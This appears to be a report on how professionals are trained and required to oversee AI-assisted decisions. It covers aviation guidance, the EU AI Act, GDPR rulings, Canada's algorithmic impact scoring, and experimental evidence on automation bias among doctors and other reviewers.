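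The second proposal matters most for training because EASA's plan for this work lists the regulations on licensing pilots and air traffic controllers, among others, so these may eventually require training in AI. For now, pilots' type ratings and regular checks cover the automation in their aircraft, but they need no separate AI qualification.

In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3, including operations with nobody present to supervise. Comments closed on 12 August. Airlines may not need that guidance for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals for levels 2 or 3A before 2035, or for level 3B before 2050. He advised flight schools to concentrate on level 1 for now.

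Some level 1 cockpit tools are already on display. AVweb describes one from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot still makes the decisions. Pilots would still need to supervise such a tool carefully, since a pilot in a hurry may accept the first option it offers.

EASA's approach to tools used on the ground may be useful to other professions. It told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should meet a standard that reflects the risk. Under this principle, a firm that stopped checking every output would need stronger evidence about the tool. The RICS rule on dip sampling does not require that evidence.

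### How far other professions can copy aviation

Pilot training depends on the aircraft being stable and documented. A manufacturer cannot freely change a certified design, and pilots are trained on important differences between variants. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that documentation can fail, but regulators could still compare the aircraft with what Boeing had told them and require changes. EASA intends to apply the same control to AI. It told Halldale that the current proposal does not allow systems to keep learning while in operation, and that developers must introduce updates through a controlled and documented process.

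A lawyer or surveyor who uses a general language model online may have no such protection against unannounced changes, and a test she passed last month may be weak evidence of how well she supervises the new version. Some providers let business customers keep a fixed version for a time. A firm that wanted to copy type ratings would probably have to use a fixed version and retest its staff before switching to another.

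Training with rehearsed failures is harder to copy for AI-assisted decisions. Aircraft engineers can list many of the parts that may fail, work out the consequences and program them into a simulator. A language model can give wrong answers in too many ways to list, even when no part of the software has broken down. A firm could collect past errors for its staff to practise finding, but the next error might look different. EASA acknowledges that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to specify fully in advance.

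Errors are also harder to notice in these professions than in flight. When an autopilot disconnects, it sounds a warning, and an engine failure changes how the aircraft moves. The pilots of Air France 447 misunderstood their situation, but they knew at once that something had happened. A false legal citation looks like a real one, and a poor valuation comes with the same confident explanation as a good one. Much of a pilot's simulator training covers what to do after a warning. Training for these professionals must therefore focus more on finding errors. Laboratory studies of failure training offer some evidence on whether practice with errors helps.

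Cost is another obstacle. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so they can share simulators, courses and examiners. A small surveying firm may use a tool that few others have. It could hardly afford an independent examination every six months, and the harm from a wrong valuation would seldom justify the expense.

Accident investigations also help the aviation industry learn from mistakes in a way that professional discipline does not. Under EU law, investigators' safety recommendations must not create a presumption of blame or liability. This lets investigators examine the pilot, the training and the design together, as they did after Air France 447. Lawyers who file false citations usually face a judge or regulator who must decide whether to sanction them, so they have less reason to explain candidly how the mistake happened.

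The comparison with pilots works best for a fixed tool that does a narrow, risky task, such as detecting bleeds on head scans. If a hospital keeps the same version, a test on local scans with known errors could serve as a radiologist's type rating for that tool. The hospital could also require radiologists to read some scans without the tool, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. For a surveyor who drafts reports with a general chatbot, a type rating would be out of date almost as soon as she earned it. She would do better to practise checking the facts and calculations in each draft against their sources.

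## Legal duties to train overseers in the European Union and Canada

The European Union and Canada have rules on supervising AI that apply across many kinds of work. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies and public bodies, including hospitals and law firms. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers decisions by the federal government about people and businesses. Both make the organisation responsible for training its staff but don't require reviewers to pass an exam.

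The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, so EASA is writing its own. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products such as aircraft, and that those on literacy and oversight do not.

### The duty to support AI literacy

The Act defines a deployer as an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that uses a head-scan tool is a deployer, and so is a self-employed surveyor who uses a chatbot to draft reports. The company that develops and sells the tool is a provider. The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

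Article 4 requires providers and deployers to address AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The article has applied since 2 February 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, rewrote it with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026).

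| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | No specific level that the organisation must guarantee |
| Role of the Commission and member states | None in this article | Support organisations, especially small ones; the Commission must publish practical examples |
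| Role of the European AI Board, which represents member states | None in this article | Adopt recommendations, including common objectives |

Both versions cover staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on the organisation's behalf, such as a contractor. Both also require the organisation to consider these people's existing knowledge, the setting and the people on whom the system will be used. A doctor who reads scans with AI should therefore get different training from a colleague who uses it to write job advertisements.

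In November 2025, the European Commission originally proposed removing organisations' duty under Article 4 to ensure AI literacy. The Commission and the member states would have encouraged organisations to ensure it instead. The Commission argued that a single requirement did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. The EU's data protection authorities objected that public encouragement should add to the duty on organisations rather than replace it, and Parliament also wanted organisations to keep a duty. The final text gives organisations a weaker duty and public authorities a new duty to help them.

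AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the result as a pragmatic recalibration that keeps literacy mandatory. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it has some interest in the duty surviving, but it is right about the law, because a firm that does nothing still breaches Article 4.

It is less clear how much the firm loses by doing very little. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether the staff knew enough for their work, although the firm could answer that it had done its best. Now a regulator has to ask whether the firm took measures that support learning, and a modest course might qualify even if several people learned little from it. RICS's minimum for surveyors is low, but it at least names four subjects that a member must understand.

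### What a firm could show a regulator

Suppose a recruitment agency with 20 employees uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. It could keep a list of its AI tools and their users, a note of what each role needs to know, and dated records of the training. The recruiters who rely on the rankings would need more training than the receptionist. They should learn, for example, that the tool may rank people lower for gaps in their employment history, and what to do when they suspect it has.

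In its published answers on the original Article 4, the Commission said that organisations did not need a certificate or a formal measurement of employees' knowledge, and could keep internal records of training and other guidance. It also warned that only asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Organisations can find further ideas in an EU repository of other organisations' literacy practices, which draws on two surveys, according to data.europa.eu, but copying these practices does not guarantee compliance.

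Attendance records are only evidence that training took place. To find out whether it worked, the agency could test its recruiters on old rankings with known errors. Article 4 does not require such a test, and most small firms probably won't run one voluntarily. A larger agency that rejects thousands of people a year based on these rankings has much less excuse for not testing its recruiters.

The Act as adopted sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach their duties for high-risk systems. Those fines do not apply to breaches of Article 4, for which penalties depend on national law. Poor training could also count against a firm in a civil claim if the claimant shows that it contributed to the harm.

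### What the overseer of a high-risk system should be able to do

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI used in hiring. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

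- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

An officer who reviews benefit claims with the help of an AI score should know that the score may be less reliable for self-employed people with irregular incomes, and whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of eligibility or something else. She also needs a way to set the score aside. If the software does not allow her to close a case without accepting the score, the provider has failed, however well the office has trained her.

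Automation bias is the hardest item on the list to address in practice. Officers, like radiologists, may know about the bias and still give in to it, even if the provider explains it in the manual and displays a warning on the screen. Trials of literacy training offer some evidence on how much such knowledge changes behaviour.

Explanations from the software may not help as much as the third item assumes. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that explanations do not necessarily enable people to recognise when a system is unsuited to a case, and may even lead them to rely on it too much. The software might correctly attribute a claim's poor score to three months without income, but the officer would still have to know that seasonal workers often have such gaps.

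For systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 60% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would accept about 36% of them, so the second check would prevent many wrong identifications. It would help less if the same lookalikes fooled both reviewers. Two checks also reject more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of them, again independently, the pair would reject almost 10%. The Act lets EU or national law waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although mistakes in these areas can be very serious.

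Article 26(2) contains the main training duty for deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The article does not prescribe hours, subjects or a test, but it requires competence as well as training, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough to show compliance. A benefits office could satisfy Article 4 with a decent course and still breach Article 26(2) by assigning reviews to an officer who cannot interpret the system's score.

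Because Article 26(2) requires "authority" and "support" as well as training, the office would have to train the officer and also deal with problems that a course cannot fix, such as the workloads and pressure from managers that hampered Poland's employment advisers.

### Which duties apply now

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including benefits, credit and hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

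A deployer may have even longer to comply if its system is already in use. The Act generally covers high-risk systems placed on the market before the duties begin only if their designs later change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate compliance deadline. Some job applicants will therefore be assessed with older hiring tools that are not required to have trained overseers, even after the requirement applies to new tools.

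The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit certain requirements for some regulated products where sectoral law already gives at least equivalent protection. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. A medical device maker could therefore follow device law on designing for oversight, but the hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the device.

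Until then, the weaker Article 4 is the AI Act's main training duty for most deployers. Professional rules also still apply, as does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which has restricted automated decisions since 2018. The GDPR can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Earlier EU law regulated such decisions, and the GDPR expanded the protection, according to Privacy Laws & Business (2025). Because of the word "solely", a bank might seem able to avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse" after reading each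 score and claiming that a person had decided.

The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision about her, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

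The court disagreed and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, the woman would have had to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

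Under the definitions used for the other cases, SCHUFA's score is advisory, since nothing happens until the lender adopts it. The ruling makes quasi-automation a legal concern, at least for scores of this kind, because how much the score determined the refusal matters as well as who signed it.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores would not prove strong reliance, because a bank's staff might have refused many of them on income and debts alone. To show independent judgement, the bank could have staff record a provisional view before they see the score, at least for a sample of applications.

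Training helps determine whether human involvement counts under the GDPR. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough. The Dutch authority issued more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidance calls for reviewers to have adequate AI literacy and to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. It also calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, comprehensive training and continuing monitoring. The guidance is more specific than the new Article 4, but it applies only to decisions about individuals that have significant effects.

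### How a Canadian system gets its level

Canada's directive avoids the problem of "solely" by covering both advisory and autonomous systems. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. A SCHUFA-style score would be covered if a federal department used it to help decide whether to pay someone a benefit.

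The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, not an act of parliament. It does not bind provinces or private companies. The Financial Administration Act determines what measures the Treasury Board can take against a department.

Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures that would reduce it. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum risk scores:

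| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Data | 55 |
| Total | 169 |

If the answers about reducing risk earn at least 80% of their 77 points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. It then divides the score by 169 to get a percentage. A system is Level I (little or no impact) at up to 25%, Level II (moderate impact) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high impact) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

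The impact level depends on more than the harm a wrong decision could cause. Questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision would get only 60 points from those areas, or 36% of the total available, and would need at least 27 more from other areas to reach Level III. A system that uses sensitive personal data would quite likely get them.

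The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about a supplier's algorithm could therefore get a lower score than one that investigated and found a problem. A cautious rule would require the highest-scoring option until the department knew the answer.

The department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the results. Carrying out the required safeguards does not change the level without a new assessment. The department must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

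### Training and human involvement at each level

The Canadian government amended the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table compares the 2023 version of the directive with the draft amendments in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The final text did not follow the draft exactly, so the draft shows the direction of the change rather than the current rule.

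| Level | Training in 2023 | Training in the 2024 draft | Human involvement in 2023 | Human involvement in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Role-based, on using and explaining the system at a high level | System may decide without direct human involvement | As in 2023, but people check quality and can override |
| II | Documentation on design and function | As at Level I | As at Level I | As at Level I |
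| III | Documentation and completed courses | Recurring and role-based, including technical aspects | Specific points for intervention, and a person makes the final decision | As in 2023, and people review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness |
| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | As at Level III | As at Level III | As at Level III |

AI may make decisions autonomously at the first two levels but may only advise at the others. According to the Secretariat's May 2026 page on the assessment, the extent of human involvement still rises with the level. The line between deciding and advising depends on the system's likely impact and is clearer than those most professional bodies have drawn. RICS, by contrast, relaxes its checks when a firm automates its output or produces a lot of it.

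The draft would have given everyone who works with a Level I or II system some training. That makes sense, because someone still has to notice when an autonomous system goes wrong. But the draft dropped the 2023 requirement to verify that people at Level IV had completed their courses. Neither the draft nor the 2023 version requires testing whether reviewers can find errors.

The draft would also require departments to document each time a person overrides the system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and to use the findings to correct problems. This may prove more useful than the courses, because the record of overrides would supply some of the data needed to measure how well officers review.

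### One benefits decision

Suppose a department wants AI to recommend whether to approve claims for a disability benefit. The proposal scores 14 points for the project, 10 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the type of decision, 30 for impact and 26 for data. The total is 95 out of 169, or 56%, which makes the system Level III. Under the 2023 rules, the officers must complete training courses, an officer must make the final decision on every claim, and the head of the department must approve the system before launch.

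Now suppose the department also reports good consultation, data checks, audit trails and privacy protection, and earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk. That is just over 80%, so its risk score falls by 15% to 80.75, or 48%, which makes the system Level II. At that level, the AI may refuse a claim without an officer reviewing it, and the staff need only documentation.

The safeguards in the second version, an audit trail and an easy appeal, could help some claimants more than an officer who approves whatever the system recommends. But the deduction is based on the department's answers about its safeguards, and a claimant who no longer gets an officer's review has no guarantee that those safeguards work. For refusals of a disability benefit, it would be safer not to let the deduction remove the final human decision.

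Real assessments can produce low scores. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers machine learning in Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I under the older rules, so it needed no peer review and its decisions could take effect without direct human involvement. Thirty points would be about 18% of the current maximum, although the questionnaire has since changed.

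Part of that project reorders the programme's workload so that active claims come first. The low level is easy to understand, because this is less drastic than refusing a claim. But if the system wrongly treated an active claim as inactive, a person without a salary might wait longer for money, and anyone reviewing only the claims at the top of the queue would not notice.

### Whether departments comply

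Departments publish their assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. These include assessments for a disability benefit at Veterans Affairs and for tools that process applications from privately sponsored refugees. The public can examine more than most private deployers disclose, and researchers can check whether the reported level seems plausible.

The portal does not show systems that a department failed to assess. Nearly half of the published assessments come from the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That department may use more automation than others or be more diligent about reporting it. The same report found that assessments improve when agencies bring in legal and subject experts. IT departments often ran earlier assessments, and their staff may know little about human rights or the lives of the people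 affected.

An assessment is also weak evidence about training because it states what the directive requires at the system's level, but not how many officers took a course, what the course taught or whether they supervised better afterwards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had already listed the timing of publication and the peer review process among the directive's difficulties. Under the 2024 draft, the Secretariat would publish an annual summary of what departments report. That summary would be considerably more useful if it included figures on completed training and overrides.

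### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules like these are flawed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that an official be able to override the output, and some require meaningful human involvement. His first objection is that all these policies depend on effective human oversight, when the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot provide it.

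He draws on research showing that people follow wrong advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. In experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, people used an algorithm's risk score to help predict outcomes such as whether a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. They could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. They did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and they responded to its scores in racially biased ways. An official's power to override a score could therefore make decisions less accurate and less fair.

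His second, political objection is that requiring human oversight reassures people that a risky algorithm is safe, so a government can adopt one it should have rejected. The vendor and the agency can then blame the front-line official for the result, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. A trained official who was never likely to catch the error does not help a claimant wrongly refused a disability benefit, and the official's presence may be why the government felt able to buy the system.

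Green would instead require an agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that any oversight it proposes works. The public and its representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve it. If officers could not improve on the system's decisions in a trial, the agency could not count them as a safeguard.

The evidence from the experiments with Chen is limited because the participants were ordinary people recruited online, not judges who handle such cases every week and answer for the result. A study of child welfare screening in Pennsylvania was more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a period when a technical fault gave workers some wrong risk scores, and found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had other information about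 the families, which may have helped them notice the errors. The study does not show that they caught most of the errors, but it does show that experienced staff can add something a score lacks.

Green's second objection is the stronger one for the EU and Canada, because under both sets of rules an organisation can point to training and a human decision without measuring whether either reduces errors. Canada comes closer to his alternative, since the highest-impact systems need the Treasury Board's approval and departments must publish their assessments before launch. But ministers and officials decide whether to approve those systems, and the public has little chance to stop a system that the department has already built.

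### The case for graded duties

Green's test is arguably too demanding for some systems, though about right for others. EDPS (2026) argues that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust processes for high-risk uses and lighter ones elsewhere. Software that sorts post into folders, for example, does not need a public vote. An employee can move a misfiled letter, and basic training should be enough.

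Graded duties also let an agency focus its effort where it matters. For example, a department with 1,000 hours for training and testing and 500 staff who use AI could give everyone two hours. If only 40 of them review refusals of benefits, it could instead give each reviewer 13.5 hours and everyone else one hour. The reviewers would then have enough time for a serious set of practice cases, with some left to repeat them after a software update.

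Grading duties by risk depends on a sound scoring method, and in Canada a generous deduction or an unanswered question can lower the requirements. Both Canada and the EU rely more heavily on a trained person as risk rises, but Green doubts that the person will help in high-risk cases. More hours of training do not address that doubt, so the duties at the highest levels also have to differ in kind from those below.

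A better top grade would include his demand for evidence. Before a benefits department relied on officers to catch wrong refusals, it could test them on past claims with known right answers and publish the results. The Act's general wording would allow this, since a regulator could treat the results as evidence of competence under Article 26(2). Canada could require such tests in the directive for Levels III and IV. If the officers made the decisions worse, the department would have to improve the system, change how the officers work or stop using AI for those claims.

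## Experiments on training and reliance on AI

Researchers have seldom compared trained people with similar untrained people to see whether training helps them catch errors in AI-assisted decisions. Most experiments measure how far people follow AI advice, and the best-known recent trials gave every participant the same training. A benefits office that tested only trained officers on past claims would learn how many errors they catch, but not whether the training had helped.

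### How far wrong advice misleads readers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one to a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. The researchers prepared suggested categories, 12 of them deliberately wrong, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
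|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but the more experienced ones did much better when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms, though that group had only five people.

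These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a very poor rate for a commercial tool. No patient depended on the answers. An answer in a neighbouring category counted as wrong even if the radiologist would have noticed the cancer. Nobody read the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

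In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore come from cases that are hard for both doctors and software. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant in so small a study.

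Visible suggestions also helped the doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, though the people who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

AI advice can improve results in real clinics, despite the errors seen in laboratory experiments. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers. Women in the AI group were no more likely to have a cancer appear between screening rounds. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it does not show how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

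Automation bias seems to depend a good deal on the participants and their task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found evidence of the bias and four did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found the bias had recruited online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

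### Experience is not the same as training

Several studies compare experienced and inexperienced people, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, a higher level of training was associated with about 91% lower odds of automation bias. But only 20 residents took part, and they judged written descriptions instead of images. The more senior residents had also spent longer reading scans, and a course on AI cannot replace that experience.

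*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI support in pathology, where doctors examine tissue for disease, and found that more experienced participants relied less on the software. It warns that they may therefore underuse accurate advice. It also found that time pressure increased reliance, a problem a hospital can address without a training course.

False overrides, in which people reject correct advice, show up more clearly in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared American military cadets with the general public. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets did not seem readier than the public to accept correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the study does not show what caused the difference. It does suggest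 that a course that teaches only wariness could address the less common of the two mistakes.

### Two trials of doctors with AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan. One tested whether access to a language model improved diagnosis, and the other tested what happened when the model's advice was wrong. In both, each doctor had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases.

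The first column below follows *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, and the second follows *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

| | Access trial | Wrong-advice trial |
|---|---|---|
| When it ran | December 2024 to May 2025 | June to August 2025 |
| Training, given to everyone | 20 hours according to LUMS; the registration says at least 10 | 20 hours |
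| Doctors analysed | 58 | 44 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| What one group received | The model and conventional resources | Model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases |
| What the other group received | Conventional resources only | Model advice without deliberate errors |
| Mean diagnostic scores | 71.4% with the model, 42.6% without it | 73.3% with the errors, 84.9% without them |
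| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 27.5 points higher with the model (22.8 to 32.2) | 14.0 points lower with the errors (8.3 to 19.7) |

The courses covered how to use the model, write prompts and evaluate its output. According to LUMS, they included how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Twenty hours is far longer than most courses that professional bodies offer, and RICS requires only one hour every three years.

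The score covered the doctors' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their final diagnosis. According to the registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in. In the wrong-advice trial, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was also less accurate, at 76.1% with the errors and 90.5% without them.

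Neither trial shows whether the training worked, because everyone in both had taken it. The groups differed only in their access to the model or the quality of its advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract for a talk on these trials at KAUST, a Saudi university, nevertheless attributes the 27.5-point gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention". Untrained doctors with the same model might have scored 70%, in which case the course added almost nothing, or 45%, in which case it produced nearly all the gain, and the trial doesn't rule out either.

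To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed four groups: trained doctors with and without the model, and untrained doctors with and without it. If access to the model had helped the trained doctors more than the untrained ones, the researchers could have concluded that training improved the use of AI.

The wrong-advice trial has the same limitation. It shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. But untrained doctors might have lost 25 points instead of 14, in which case the course would have been quite successful.

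The KAUST abstract describes the 14-point loss as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the control group received advice without deliberate errors, so some of the loss may simply reflect the lack of good advice in three cases. If the doctors in the wrong-advice group scored 84.9% on their three cases with sound advice, like the control group, they would have averaged about 62% on the other three. That is still above the 42.6% that doctors without the model scored in the access trial. This is only a rough check because the cases and doctors may not be comparable, but it shows why a group without AI would have been valuable.

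The doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The average loss therefore includes doctors who never saw the bad advice, and was probably larger among those who read it.

In the access trial, GPT-4o alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. LUMS reports that the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributed to warning signs and context that the model had missed. On average, though, the doctors lost more by departing from the model, or by not consulting it, than they gained. Teaching them to doubt the model more could have lowered their scores.

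### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

An earlier trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors access to a language model. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave one group of American doctors GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, but did not train them to use it. Sánchez reports that this group scored 76%, against 74% for the doctors without GPT-4 (P = 0.60), and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The two trials don't establish that training raised the gain from two points to 27.5, because they also differed in the model, the country and how well the doctors did without AI. Doctors who already score 74% have much less room to improve than doctors who score 42.6%. Training may still matter, as Cusacovich and colleagues suggest when they write that gains may depend on structured training or collaborative workflows rather than on access alone. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the trial that used it is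 better evidence about how doctors first used language models than about what current ones can do for them.

### Studies that vary the training

An older laboratory experiment, reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), comes closer to answering the question. In it, 24 people ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid fail on rare occasions. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

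People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more. Across the experiment, participants who followed a wrong recommendation also tended to be the ones who checked least. This is the best direct evidence for practising on known errors rather than only hearing about them. But the purpose of checking is to catch errors, and 24 people are too few to estimate reliably how many more errors the training would prevent. The participants were also not professionals at work, and the study does not show whether the habit of checking would last for months.

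The mechanism could plausibly work in other jobs, but the benefit may be limited to the kinds of error included in the training. A surveyor who caught her valuation tool using the wrong floor area during training has a reason to check the floor area next time, but not the sale dates of the comparable houses, unless the training included that error too.

Newer studies do vary AI literacy, but they measure outcomes other than reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about AI through a short exercise in which they played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they scored significantly higher than a control group on a scale of AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4). Their lead was largest on data literacy and on programming AI. The two groups scored almost the same on AI ethics and on recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 and 5.42), which is the part of the scale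 closest to noticing bad influence.

Medical schools are also trying exercises closer to supervision. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot built into a web application. This is a sensible design for a course, but to show that it works, a school would need to compare these students with others who had not taken it.

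No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned professionals to AI training and then counted both the errors they caught and their false overrides. The quizzes in RSNA's certificate course tested knowledge, so their results do not fill this gap. Research on doctors' thinking without AI also gives reason for caution. Sánchez notes that interventions aimed only at reducing cognitive biases have had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as those biases do. A doctor who has learned about automation bias will still struggle to spot a wrong diagnosis if she doesn't know the disease.

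### Explanations and citations

A developer can change what the reviewer sees instead of training her. The obvious change is to show her the reasons for the software's output so that she can check them, though the evidence that this helps is mixed at best.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers that 46 doctors gave with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. The study also looked at what happened when the model's advice came with a supporting citation:

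| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doctors who adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
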